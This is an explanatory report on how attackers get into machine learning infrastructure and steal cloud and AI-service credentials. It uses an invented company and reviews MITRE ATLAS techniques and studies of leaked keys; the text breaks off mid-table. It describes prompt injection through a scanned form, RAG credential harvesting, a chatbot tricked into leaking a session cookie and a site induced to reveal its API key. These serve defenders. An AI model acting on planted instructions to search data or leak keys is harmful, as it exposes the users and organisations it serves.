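# How attackers gain access to machine learning infrastructure and the cloud accounts that host models

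## How models are hosted and how access is granted

Machine learning infrastructure is the computers, storage and software that an organisation uses to train and store AI models and run them for its users. Many organisations rent most of it from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. Many also pay for a hosted model service, such as Amazon Bedrock or Azure OpenAI, which runs models in the cloud and charges customers by use. An outsider who wants computing time, data or a copy of a model has to get in roughly as an employee does, by reaching a machine over a network and presenting a credential. A credential is anything the machine accepts as proof of identity, such as a password, a key, a token or the cookie that keeps a browser signed in. How attackers get in therefore depends mostly on which machines answer connections from outside and who holds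 which credentials.

### The parts of a machine learning system

Brackwater, a company invented for this example, has sixty employees and sells software that reads insurance claims. Insurers send it scanned forms and letters, and the software picks out names, dates, injuries and sums of money. Brackwater downloads an open model and trains it further on old claims. In practice, the model is a file of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

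Work on a model begins in a notebook, a web page where a data scientist writes code a few lines at a time, runs it and sees the result underneath. The page opens on a laptop, but the code runs on a rented cloud machine and can access whatever that machine can.

When an experiment looks promising, the data scientist sends it from the notebook to the training cluster, a group of machines that split one large job between them. The machines have graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic of training, and they exchange data constantly while the job runs. They read claims from storage and, at the end, write new weights to the model store, where Brackwater keeps every version it has trained. The weights are large but ordinary files, and anyone who copies them has the model.

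The container registry stores containers, each of which packages a program with the libraries it needs so that it runs the same way on any machine. Whenever a developer changes the code, an automated build system adds a new container to the registry. The cluster and the servers then fetch and run it with no one checking it, so anyone who can replace a container in the registry can choose what those machines run next.

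Brackwater runs its own model on vLLM, a free inference server, which is software that loads a model and answers requests to it. Customers reach the server only through Brackwater's web application, which passes their pages to it and gets the extracted fields back. The small model writes poor letters, so the web application uses a larger model, run by a hosted model service, to draft replies to claimants. Brackwater holds no part of the larger model, only the secret that the service uses to identify which account to bill.

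### The control side of a cloud account

Everything except the hosted model runs inside one cloud account, which has a control plane and a data plane. People and programs use the control plane to create, change, list and delete resources, and the data plane is those resources in operation. In AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, launching a machine or creating a storage bucket belongs to the control plane, while the running machine and the reading and writing of files in the bucket belong to the data plane. To launch a machine, AWS's control plane finds a physical computer with room, connects the new machine to the network, attaches a disk, applies firewall rules and generates credentials for it.

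An intruder who breaks into Brackwater's inference server controls one machine and perhaps whatever that machine can reach. A control-side credential with wide permissions would let them do much more without breaking into anything. They could start fifty GPU machines, open the firewall in front of the training cluster, or create a new login for themselves. Two of Brackwater's engineers need control-side access, but its web application does not.

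### How a cloud provider decides whom to admit

On either side, the provider checks which identity sent each request and whether that identity is allowed to take the requested action. The provider does not check requests to software that Brackwater runs itself, such as the inference server, unless somebody puts such a check in front of it.

People usually prove their identity with a password and a second factor, a device that answers a challenge at sign-in, so a stolen password alone is not enough. AWS's *Security best practices in IAM* (Identity and Access Management, the part of AWS that handles identities and permissions) recommends passkeys and security keys because they resist phishing, which means tricking people into handing over their credentials. It also recommends that staff sign in through a central login system and use temporary credentials. Each AWS account begins with a root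 user, who signs in with an email address and password. AWS's *Initial Access*, a list of the ways into an AWS account, warns that an attacker who takes over the root user has complete access.

Programs cannot answer a sign-in prompt on a phone, so they commonly use an API key, a secret string that identifies the calling account to a service. Many API keys are long-lived, meaning that they work until someone revokes them. Google Cloud also gives programs their own identities, called service accounts, which have no password and sign in with a cryptographic key. According to Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing service account keys*, such a key can be more useful to a thief than a password. A leaked password will probably fail if the account requires a second sign-in step, but a leaked service account key will probably work because service accounts have no second step. These keys also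 never expire by default. For production systems, Google Cloud advises using keys without an expiry date and having staff replace them on a schedule, because a system stops working when its key expires.

With most AWS credentials, a program uses the secret to compute a signature for each request and never sends the secret itself. The cloud security company Wiz explained in *A new type of long-lived key on AWS* that a program using a Bedrock API key instead sends the key in the request, over an encrypted connection, and that anyone who has the key can use it. Programs send Anthropic's API keys the same way.

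A role is a set of permissions in a cloud account that a person or machine can take on temporarily. It has no password or permanent key. Whoever takes it on receives a token, a credential that expires after a set time. AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* gives lifetimes from a few minutes to several hours, after which AWS refuses any request made with the token. An attacker who finds a token in last month's backup can't use it, but an attacker who has access to the machine that receives the tokens can keep using the role, because a new token arrives before the old one expires.

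Machines take on roles too. When Brackwater's engineers launched the machine for the inference server, they attached a role that permits reading the model store. Programs on the machine fetch the role's token from the metadata service, an address inside a cloud machine that returns the machine's own credentials, so nobody has to paste a key into a file. But AWS makes the token available to every application on the machine, including any program an intruder manages to start there.

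Programs outside the cloud account can get short-lived tokens through workload identity federation. In OpenAI's version, described in *Workload identity federation*, a program presents a signed token from an identity provider that the customer's administrator has chosen to trust. OpenAI verifies the token, checks its contents against the administrator's rules (such as which code repository the program belongs to), and returns a short-lived OpenAI token. Anthropic opened the same method to its customers in June 2026, according to its *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). Anthropic's *Authentication* notes that a permanent secret one step earlier in the chain, such as a static cloud key that can obtain the signed tokens, can undo the benefit.

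Providers still offer permanent keys. Anthropic's customers can set a key to expire after three hours, after thirty days or never, unless their organisation has set a maximum lifetime. AWS's *API keys* recommends Bedrock keys that last at most twelve hours for production and long-term keys only for exploration, but exploration is when a data scientist is likely to paste a key into a notebook and forget about it.

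After the provider identifies a user, permissions determine what that user can do. The standard advice is least privilege, which means granting only the permissions a task requires. AWS accepts that customers may start with broad permissions while they explore and narrow them later, but the narrowing is easy to postpone. Wiz found that creating a long-term Bedrock key through the AWS website attached a ready-made set of permissions with "Limited" in its name that covered more than half of the privileges in Bedrock. Most users need only to send requests to models, but these permissions included the right to delete guardrails, which filter what goes into and comes out of a model.

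Brackwater has ended up with a mixture of these methods, as companies do:

| Part | Who normally connects | What they present |
|---|---|---|
| Notebooks | Data scientists | Company login with a second factor, though some old login keys still work |
| Training cluster | Notebooks and the cluster's own machines | Nothing, beyond being on the private network |
| Model store | Cluster (writes), notebooks and inference server (read) | Short-lived tokens from machine roles |
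| Container registry | Build system (writes), cluster and servers (read) | A long-lived key for writing, machine roles for reading |
| Inference server | Web application | An API key, on the private network |
| Hosted model service | Web application and data scientists | Long-lived API keys |
| Control side of the account | Two engineers | Company login with a second factor, then a role |

### Why these systems attract intruders

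GPU machines are among the most expensive things a cloud provider rents out, and an intruder can profit from them without reading any of the victim's files. AWS describes the general case, in which an attacker who takes over an application on a rented machine can use the machine for their own computing while the account owner pays. A stolen key to a hosted model service gives an attacker much the same benefit with less effort, since there is no machine to break into.

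The machines also hold Brackwater's claims, which contain people's medical and financial details. Training needs all the claims together, so the cluster has permission to read every insurer's files, a permission no single employee has. The machines hold the model's weights too, which took months of work and run just as well on someone else's hardware.

Access to machine learning systems is often poorly controlled, partly because many of the tools are designed to run whatever code they receive. Remote code execution, an outsider's ability to run programs of their choice on someone else's machine, is among the worst flaws most software can have, but running submitted code is the purpose of a notebook or training cluster. Ray, a framework for spreading this work across many machines, does not distinguish between "a tuning experiment, a rootkit install, or an S3 bucket inspection", according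 to Ray's *Security* (a rootkit hides an intruder's presence, and S3 is AWS's file storage). Anyone who can reach Ray's dashboard or job service over the network can run code on the cluster, and Ray's developers leave isolation to whoever sets up that network. Open-source Ray did not enforce a login on its dashboard or programming interface until late 2025 (Saglam, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, 2025). It now supports a shared token, which Ray's developers present as a supplement to network isolation, not a replacement.

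Inference servers have a similar problem. When vLLM spreads a large model over several machines, the traffic between them is insecure by default, according to vLLM's *Security*. The underlying library, PyTorch, omits any authorisation check for the sake of speed, sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere. An operator can set an API key on the server, but the key protects only some of its functions, so *Security* recommends adding a proxy that passes on only the requests the operator allows. These arrangements are defensible on an isolated network, but the isolation is then the only protection, and one engineer can end it by opening outside access to check a training run from home.

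Machine learning teams also accumulate keys to outside services. A notebook at Brackwater may need credentials for the hosted model service, the container registry, the site that distributes open models and a tool that records experiments, and people in a hurry put them all in one file. It isn't always clear who is responsible for noticing this. At Brackwater the data scientists set up their own machines, and the IT staff didn't know about the training cluster until they saw the bill. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, asks organisations to identify the security boundaries of their IT environment and how the AI system fits within them.

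### Initial access and credential access

Security specialists divide an attack into stages, usually with terms from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacks on computer systems by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. ATT&CK sorts attacks by tactic, the attacker's aim at one stage, and technique, a way of reaching that aim. Initial access is the stage in which an outsider first gets into a system. MITRE's *Initial Access* lists techniques such as phishing, exploiting a weakness in internet-facing software, and logging in with someone's valid account. Some of these footholds last, but others end when the password changes.

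Credential access is the stage in which an attacker obtains passwords, keys, tokens or session cookies. MITRE defines it more narrowly, as stealing account names and passwords. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), the companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems, uses the same wording. The definition in MITRE's *Credential Access* (2018), written for attacks on mobile phones, adds tokens and cryptographic keys. It suits a cloud account better, because much of what is worth stealing at Brackwater is neither an account name nor a password.

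Initial access and credential access can each lead to the other. Suppose an attacker obtains a former contractor's login key that still works on the machine behind Brackwater's notebooks. Logging in with it is initial access. On that machine the attacker finds the token for the machine's role, which can read the model store, an API key for the hosted model service in the text of a notebook, and the build system's key to the container registry, which a data scientist borrowed to publish a container and never deleted. Collecting these is credential access. The attacker uses the token to copy the weights, the API key to run models at Brackwater's expense, and the registry key to replace the inference server's container. When the server next restarts, it runs the attacker's program, which gives them a foothold on another machine with its own role and token. None of these steps needed a software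 flaw.

Google Cloud warns that an intruder who lacks permission for a resource may be able to read a key file, left on a machine or file share, that has the permission. It concludes that a key should be protected as carefully as the resources it gives access to. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2020) describes a case that doesn't require a key file, in which an intruder on an Azure machine with an attached identity can request tokens as that machine and use them to move further through the cloud environment. MITRE also describes attackers who add their own long-lasting credentials to a compromised account, which preserves their access and can let them bypass multi-factor authentication.

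An attacker can also steal credentials before gaining any access, for example by tricking an engineer into revealing a password. The login that follows is hard to distinguish from the engineer's own.

How far an attacker gets with these steps depends heavily on permissions. If the registry key had been read-only, the attacker would still have obtained the weights and free use of the hosted models, but could not have used that key to take over the inference server.

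## What MITRE ATLAS records about the two tactics

ATLAS gives each attack technique a code so that defenders can compare break-ins that look different. Four codes apply to the Brackwater break-in. Logging in with the former contractor's key is Valid Accounts (AML.T0012), and taking API keys from a notebook is Unsecured Credentials (AML.T0055). Using the machine's token to copy the weights is Application Access Token (AML.T0091.000). Replacing the inference server's container is Container Registry (AML.T0010.004), a form of supply chain compromise.

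### How the catalogue is built

The July 2026 release of ATLAS (2026.07) contains 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 68 case studies. In ATLAS codes, TA marks a tactic and T marks a technique. A sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique, and its code adds three digits to the technique's code.

A technique can serve more than one tactic. Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) means giving a model input that makes it answer wrongly. MITRE files it under Defense Evasion where researchers got past a detector of malware traffic, under Impact where they made a translation service produce vulgar output, and under Initial Access where fraudsters fooled a face check to get into a tax system.

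Each case study has a summary, an actor, a target, a date and a chain of numbered steps. Each step has a short description, one technique, one tactic and a pointer to the next step. MITRE labels each case either Incident or Exercise, and there are currently 18 incidents and 50 exercises. The catalogue also lists mitigations, which are countermeasures linked to the techniques they hinder.

Since September 2025 every technique has also had a maturity label. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the three labels by the evidence behind them:

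- Feasible: someone has made the technique work in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: the technique has worked in a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: a real attacker has used the technique in an incident aimed at an AI system.

Of the 101 techniques, not counting sub-techniques, 45 are labeled Realized, 51 Demonstrated and 5 Feasible. A technique needs only one incident to be labeled Realized, so the label doesn't show how often attackers use the technique.

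Most of this design comes from ATT&CK. In October 2021, ATLAS had 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK, and 30 techniques (MITRE, 2021). Today 14 of the 16 tactics still have an ATT&CK counterpart, all except AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging (preparing an attack on a particular model). A smaller share of the techniques overlap, with 28 of the 101 having an ATT&CK number. ATT&CK is also much larger. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April lists 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques for business systems.

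The two catalogues differ in what they accept as evidence. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations". According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS*, ATLAS draws on both observed attacks and "realistic demonstrations from AI red teams and security groups". This is why it includes 50 exercises. Including demonstrations makes sense in a young field, where a catalogue limited to observed attacks would be nearly empty. However, a technique's presence in ATLAS is weaker evidence of criminal use than its presence in ATT&CK.

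### Seven techniques for getting in

| Code | Technique | Added | Maturity | ATT&CK number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0010 | AI Supply Chain Compromise | May 2021 | Realized | none |
| AML.T0012 | Valid Accounts | January 2022 | Realized | T1078 |
| AML.T0015 | Evade AI Model | May 2021 | Realized | none |
| AML.T0049 | Exploit Public-Facing Application | February 2023 | Realized | T1190 |
| AML.T0052 | Phishing | October 2023 | Realized | T1566 |
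| AML.T0078 | Drive-by Compromise | April 2025 | Demonstrated | T1189 |
| AML.T0093 | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application | October 2025 | Demonstrated | none |

Valid Accounts, the simplest of these techniques, is the use of somebody else's working credential. MITRE explicitly includes API keys for AI services, so the technique covers the LLM Jacking case, in which thieves ran hosted models on other people's cloud accounts.

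Exploit Public-Facing Application covers attacks on a weakness in anything that accepts connections from the internet. The weakness can be "a bug, a glitch, or a design vulnerability". Because design vulnerabilities count, the exposed Ray clusters in the ShadowRay case fit, even though Ray's developers dispute that its lack of a login was a flaw.

In an AI Supply Chain Compromise, the attacker tampers with something that the victim will later fetch and trust. Of the six sub-techniques, MITRE marks those for AI software, data, models and AI agent tools as Realized, container registries as Demonstrated and hardware as Feasible. (An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools such as a shell, email or a database.) MITRE includes models because loading one often runs code saved in the model file, so a downloaded model can carry malware.

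Phishing has two sub-techniques that use generative AI. In one, a language model converses with the target to draw out private information. In the other, Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (AML.T0052.001), the attacker imitates a trusted person's voice or face. A few seconds of public audio can be enough to clone a voice. MITRE labels this second sub-technique Feasible, the lowest label, which means that it works in a research setting. Yet the entry cites a scam that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million and a voice deepfake that compromised the cloud services of Retool, a software company. MITRE may reserve the Realized label for attacks on AI systems, and these attackers were after people and money. Even so, Feasible is an odd label for a technique that has already been used in successful attacks.

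Evade AI Model is the technique least related to cloud accounts. It counts as a way to gain access because some systems use a model to decide whom to admit. Two people in China bought identity details and face photographs on a black market, turned the photographs into videos, and used them to pass the facial recognition check of a local government tax system. They then sent invoices from a shell company and collected $77 million. Brackwater has no face check at sign-in, so an intruder there has no model to fool before reaching the notebooks.

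Drive-by Compromise and Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application both depend on prompt injection, in which a language model treats an outsider's text as instructions. In a drive-by compromise, the model or its user visits a web page that contains the text. In prompt infiltration, the attacker sends the text in an email, shared document or support ticket and waits for an AI system to read it. MITRE notes that the text may remain in the victim's system for a long time and affect several users.

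It can also be inside an image, which matters to a company that reads scanned letters. Suppose a claimant sends Brackwater a form with a line of instructions in small print. The extraction model copies the line into a field, and the larger model reads it while drafting a reply. If the larger model can only write text, the worst result is probably a strange letter, which a clerk may catch. If an engineer later connects that model to the company mailbox or the claims database, the same line could make it run a search or send an email. Neither technique breaks into a machine by itself, and the foothold each gives depends on the tools the model has.

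### Seven techniques for taking credentials

| Code | Technique | Added | Maturity | ATT&CK number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0055 | Unsecured Credentials | October 2023 | Realized | T1552 |
| AML.T0082 | RAG Credential Harvesting | September 2025 | Demonstrated | none |
| AML.T0083 | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | September 2025 | Demonstrated | none |
| AML.T0090 | OS Credential Dumping | October 2025 | Demonstrated | T1003 |
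| AML.T0098 | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | November 2025 | Demonstrated | none |
| AML.T0106 | Exploitation for Credential Access | January 2026 | Demonstrated | T1211 |
| AML.T0113 | Steal Web Session Cookie | June 2026 | Demonstrated | T1539 |

Unsecured Credentials is the only Realized technique of the seven. An intruder with access to a system searches it for secrets that people have left unprotected, for instance in text files, command history, environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to programs) or private key files.

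In OS Credential Dumping, an intruder reads secrets from the operating system's caches or a running program's memory, so the secrets can be stolen even if nobody wrote them into a file. Researchers at Lumia, a security company, used this method to extract authentication tokens from the desktop applications for Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. With such a token they could act as the user, read old conversations and interfere in new ones. Anthropic closed the report as informational because the attack starts on the victim's own machine. OpenAI also closed it as informational, and Microsoft replied that the attack bypassed no security boundary. The vendors have a point, since an intruder on a laptop can do plenty of other damage, but a stolen token also works away from the laptop.

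In Exploitation for Credential Access, the attacker uses a software flaw to get the secret. OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own devices, had such a flaw until its developers learned of it. Clicking a malicious link leaked the victim's token for the assistant's control interface, and the researcher who found the flaw could then run commands on the victim's machine.

An attacker who uses Steal Web Session Cookie may not need the password or second factor, because the user has already logged in. Researchers at the news site Cybernews got Lenovo's customer service chatbot to save harmful web code in a chat transcript. When a human support agent opened the transcript, the agent's browser sent its session cookie to the researchers.

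The remaining three techniques exist because of AI systems. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks up relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. In RAG Credential Harvesting, an attacker with access to the model can ask it for credentials in the indexed documents, such as a password someone once pasted into an internal document. The security company PromptArmor showed a version of this attack against Slack AI, in which a post in a public channel led the assistant to leak an API key from a private one.

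AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting works similarly through the tools an agent can operate, such as code repositories, email and note-taking applications. The attacker has the agent search live systems, whereas the RAG technique finds only what someone has already indexed. In Credentials from AI Agent Configuration, the attacker takes credentials from the agent's configuration without needing to query the model. Agents need credentials to query databases or call cloud services, and MITRE observes that people often keep these in poorly protected configuration files for convenience, although secure stores exist.

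In nine of the 50 exercise summaries, researchers took a key, token or cookie, or showed how to take one. All nine exercises targeted chatbots, desktop assistants, coding tools or agents built on language models. None of the summaries includes the theft of a credential from a notebook server, a training cluster or a model store, where an intruder at Brackwater would find most of the valuable credentials. Researchers reasonably focus on new problems, which skews the list toward language model applications.

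### How the agent techniques arrived

Of the seven techniques for taking credentials, only Unsecured Credentials is older than September 2025. That month, MITRE worked with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, to add fifteen techniques and sub-techniques, including RAG Credential Harvesting and Credentials from AI Agent Configuration. Others covered planting false memories in an agent, changing its configuration, discovering its tools and using them to send data out. An older entry, LLM Plugin Compromise, became AI Agent Tool Invocation.

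The next month, MITRE added the techniques OS Credential Dumping and Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, along with a new tactic, Lateral Movement, which covers an intruder's movement from one system to others. It added AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting in November. In March 2026 it added agent tools to the forms of supply chain compromise, and in July it divided the poisoning of such tools into three sub-techniques.

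Companies that use and defend AI systems did much of this work with MITRE. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits sixteen contributors to a project of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens. The project helped produce more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. It also moved ATLAS to monthly releases and added a filter that sorts techniques by maturity.

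The September 2025 release had 66 techniques and 33 case studies. The number of case studies doubled over the next ten months, and 27 of the 35 new ones are exercises. MITRE marks some agent techniques as Realized, including AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110), which real attackers have used to copy people's email. But the three techniques that collect credentials through agents or document indexes are still only marked Demonstrated.

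### The Clearview AI case, step by step

Clearview AI sells a facial recognition tool that compares a face with publicly available photographs, and law enforcement agencies have used it in investigations. The company kept its source code in a password-protected private repository, but a server misconfiguration that came to light in April 2020 let anyone register an account. A researcher at the security company spiderSilk registered and gained access to the repository. It held production credentials, Slack tokens, copies of Clearview's applications, and keys to cloud storage containing some 70,000 video samples.

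MITRE records this as ClearviewAI Misconfiguration (AML.CS0006), in four steps:

| Step | Event in the entry | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| S00 | The researcher registers an account on the misconfigured server and reaches the private code | Establish Accounts (AML.T0021) |
| S01 | Credentials in the code open Clearview's storage buckets on AWS | Data from Information Repositories (AML.T0036) |
| S02 | Attackers could have downloaded training data and learned about the models from the code | Acquire Public AI Artifacts (AML.T0002) |
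| S03 | Attackers could then have damaged later releases and made the facial recognition worse | Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031) |

The events clearly fit both tactics, since an outsider gets a first foothold, finds credentials and uses them to go further. None of the four codes, however, is among the fourteen techniques in the tables above. The description of step S00 contains the words "gained initial access", but MITRE files the step under Resource Development, the tactic for gathering accounts, tools and other resources for an attack.

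This is partly because the entry dates from October 2020, as does the catalogue, and Unsecured Credentials was added three years later. Someone coding the case now could file the open registration as Exploit Public-Facing Application, the keys in the code as Unsecured Credentials, and the use of those keys on the storage buckets as Valid Accounts. MITRE revised the entry in March 2025, but the steps listed in July 2026 still use the old codes.

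The last two steps didn't happen. They describe what an attacker could have done with the access, but the table of codes doesn't distinguish them from the steps that did happen. The code for S02 also fits poorly, since the training data and source code were not public. A researcher found a misconfigured setting and many keys, but someone reading only the codes would conclude that somebody had gathered public material and degraded a facial recognition model.

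The entry is labeled Incident, although the only known intruder was a researcher. By contrast, the MathGPT case is labeled Exercise, even though a user got a live mathematics website to reveal its secret key for OpenAI's GPT-3 and the summary calls this an incident.

### Gaps and errors

After the Clearview case, a count of how many cases use each technique would look more exact than it is. The summaries are a better basis for counting. Of the 18 incidents, eight concern access to AI systems and accounts, or malicious components sent to people who build or use AI tools:

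- Stolen or exposed credentials: the LLM Jacking case, and a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139, which collected exposed customer credentials and used them to make illicit images through Azure OpenAI.
- Open or badly configured systems: ShadowRay and Clearview AI.
- Malicious components: a fake dependency of PyTorch, models carrying malware on the sharing site Hugging Face, a tampered version of Amazon's coding assistant Q, and an impostor of the Postmark email tool for agents.

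The other ten incidents involve other attacks, such as fooling identity checks, evading phishing detectors, or malware that uses a language model to write its commands. Eight cases are too few to rank the routes by how common they are, and they vary in how far the attack got. For example, the tampered version of Amazon Q reached users, but according to AWS a syntax error kept the malicious code from running.

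The exercises vary just as much, and some are more useful to a defender than the incidents. A few took place entirely in a laboratory. In another, researchers at the security company Trend Micro surveyed the internet and found over 8,000 misconfigured private container registries. About 70% of them let outsiders write as well as read, and write access is all that the container swap at Brackwater requires. The researchers attacked nothing, so the label Exercise is fair, but real attackers could have used the same access.

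Six of the seven credential techniques have only the maturity label Demonstrated, but criminals may already use them, because the label Realized requires an incident aimed at an AI system. Attackers steal session cookies and read passwords out of memory on all kinds of computers, which is why ATT&CK includes both techniques. A defender can therefore learn very little about the danger from the label Demonstrated on entries that ATLAS borrowed from ATT&CK. The label is more informative for the three agent and RAG techniques, which have no history outside AI systems.

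For anyone running models in the cloud, the most important omission from ATLAS is the metadata service, which no technique or sub-technique mentions. The nearest entry, Unsecured Credentials, describes carelessly stored secrets, but nobody stored the role's token on Brackwater's inference server. ATT&CK has a sub-technique for the metadata service, Cloud Instance Metadata API (T1552.005). ATLAS refers to the parent technique, T1552, but does not include the sub-technique.

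The use of stolen tokens is also hard to classify. ATLAS lists Use Alternate Authentication Material (AML.T0091), which covers tokens and cookies, under Lateral Movement, and Valid Accounts, which covers API keys, under Initial Access. A stolen key for a hosted model service could go under either, depending on whether the thief was already inside the victim's network. MITRE notes that tokens of this kind are a primary way for users to sign in to AI services, so anyone who studies only the two tactics in this section will miss one of the most common uses of a stolen token.

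The data also contains clear errors. The entries for Exploitation for Credential Access (AML.T0106) and Exploitation for Defense Evasion (AML.T0107) both refer to ATT&CK's T1211, which is correct only for the second. ATT&CK's number for exploiting a flaw to obtain credentials is T1212, so the reference in AML.T0106 looks like a copying error. In the sub-technique on using stolen session cookies (AML.T0091.001), the link meant for Steal Web Session Cookie (AML.T0113) leads to Deploy AI Agent (AML.T0103). The same entry's platform label lists only predictive AI, but its text is about chat histories and agent control panels.

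These slips are easy to correct, and monthly releases should help. Keeping ATLAS consistent with ATT&CK will take more work. In April 2026 MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion into two tactics, but ATLAS still had a single Defense Evasion tactic in July. ATT&CK has also begun to cover AI. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists new AI-focused techniques and a campaign in which attackers used AI to breach Mexican government systems. A security team may soon find the same behaviour in both catalogues under different codes. A team that converts its ATLAS records to ATT&CK numbers today will log a theft of credentials through a software flaw as an attempt to avoid detection.

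## How keys and logins for AI services leak or are stolen

Outsiders can get a key to Brackwater's hosted model service if somebody publishes it by accident, or they can copy it from a laptop, a supplier, or an employee they have tricked. The owner's copy still works, so the first sign of a leak may be an unusually high bill.

### Keys in public code

A data scientist at Brackwater might paste the API key into a script to test it and, weeks later, upload the script to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. If the repository (the project's files and their history) is public, anyone can read the key. The script still works, so nobody at Brackwater has a reason to look at the line containing the key again.

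GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, such as keys and passwords. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the company reports 28.65 million new secrets in commits (saved sets of changes) made public on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, an increase of 81%, including 113,000 keys for the Chinese model developer DeepSeek.

The growth is less alarming than it looks because public commits grew by 43% over the same year, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. The total also depends on how strictly GitGuardian filters out false alarms. It first counted 23,770,171 secrets for 2024, then about 21 million after it applied a stricter filter to the same data. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) calls the first figure a vendor measurement and not a census. GitGuardian also taught its software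 to recognise many more kinds of AI key in 2025, so some of the 81% may be keys that it would earlier have counted as unidentified.

Coding assistants added to the leaks for a time. In 2025, 3.2% of commits written with the help of Anthropic's Claude Code contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of public commits overall, although the gap had closed by December. For much of the year, the Claude Code commits had about twice as many lines as other commits, which may explain a good part of the difference.

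People are less careful with secrets in internal repositories. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Outsiders can't see the internal secrets unless they break in or someone makes the repository public.

### Notebooks, model sites and web pages

A notebook file stores code together with its output. If a data scientist prints a key to check that it has loaded, the key can stay in the saved output even after they rewrite the line that printed it. Anyone who later receives the notebook also receives the key.

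Keys also leak through the small applications that many model-sharing sites host, which are built on the shared models. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) examined such applications on Hugging Face, the largest of these sites, and on Replicate. It found 3,418 different leaked tokens in 4,846 applications, including keys for OpenAI, GitHub and Hugging Face itself. One user had published three applications containing the same OpenAI key. Hugging Face runs a secret scanner, but it missed many tokens written directly into the code.

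Hugging Face also lets owners store keys separately from the code, which is much safer but means trusting the site to guard them. On 1 June 2024 it disclosed that someone had accessed some of these stored secrets without authorisation, and advised affected users to replace their keys.

Containers can leak keys that a developer has deleted. A container consists of layers, one for each step of building it, and deleting a file in a later layer only hides it. A developer who copies in a file of keys, uses it during the build and then deletes it therefore still ships the keys. The Hugging Face and Replicate study found 357 leaked tokens in containers on Hugging Face and 393 in containers on Replicate.

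Web applications can expose keys to every visitor. Before a site goes live, build tools usually pack its code into a few large files for the browser, and a wrong setting can include a secret in those files. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched the landing pages of about 10 million websites for keys to 14 services. Of the keys they found in JavaScript, the language that browsers run, 62% were in packed files. A developer at Brackwater could therefore find no key in the web application's source code even though the published site contains one.

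### How scanners recognise a key

A secret scanner searches files for strings that could be credentials. Keys with a known format are the easiest to find. Many issuers begin every key with the same few characters, or fix its length and layout, so a scanner can check for a list of known patterns. The scanner's accuracy depends on the pattern. Tokens for the messaging service Telegram consist of a number, a colon and a run of letters and digits, and 85% of the strings that Demir and colleagues matched to that pattern were working tokens. The pattern for GitHub tokens also matched ordinary identifiers that websites use for visitors and files, and only 119 of its 1.9 million matches were working tokens.

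Passwords and home-made keys have no fixed format, so scanners test how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, which rises as a string's characters become more varied. If each character *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the string, the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ bits per character. Eight identical characters score 0 and eight different ones score 3. The word "password" scores 2.75, because only the *s* repeats. A long random key scores higher than ordinary text, but a short password that somebody made up may not, so scanners also look at the surrounding words. GitGuardian adds a machine learning model to reduce false alarms.

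A scanner can then test whether the key works by sending the issuer a harmless request, such as one for the name of the account the key belongs to, and checking whether the issuer accepts it. The result is conclusive, but someone has to write and maintain a check for each service. GitGuardian's data includes 1.3 million secrets that it cannot check, 17,000 of which it rates as critical. A security team that deals only with confirmed keys will miss those.

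GitHub scans uploads and blocks many that contain a secret it recognises. Keys from new AI companies get through more often because GitHub has to learn each format first. GitGuardian cites DeepSeek keys as an example of this delay.

Scanners also miss some of the places where keys leak. GitHub keeps every earlier version of a repository, so a key deleted from a file remains in the history. A fork, or copy of the repository, can also contain the key, and GitHub may keep the fork's contents after its owner deletes it. Other keys are in employees' personal projects or outside code altogether. GitGuardian found that 28% of the leaks it recorded inside organisations were only in tools such as Slack and Jira, where people paste keys while fixing something in a hurry.

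Wiz's *Exposure Report*, published in November 2025, covers the private AI companies on Forbes magazine's AI 50 list, except the few with no presence on GitHub. Wiz searched full histories, deleted forks, job logs and the public projects of employees and contributors, which ordinary scans skip. It found a verified secret for 65% of the companies, including one with no public repositories. At another, a Hugging Face token in a deleted fork gave access to about 1,000 private models, and employees' keys to an experiment-tracking service exposed the training data of many private models. A single key in one employee's old project is enough to put a company in the 65%, so the figure doesn't mean that these companies are careless throughout. However, almost half of Wiz's warnings either failed to reach the company or got no reply.

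### Keys found and keys that still work

Most of these counts come from companies that sell scanning or cloud security, and large totals help their sales. Demir and colleagues, who are university researchers, show that a raw count can be far from the number of usable keys. GitGuardian publishes some comparisons of its own. It searched thousands of GitLab code-hosting servers and container registries that their owners had left open to the internet. It also searched public GitHub for settings files that connect language models to outside tools.

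| What was searched | Source | Secrets found | Still valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites, keys to 14 services | Demir and colleagues | about 2 million candidates | 1,748 (0.09%) |
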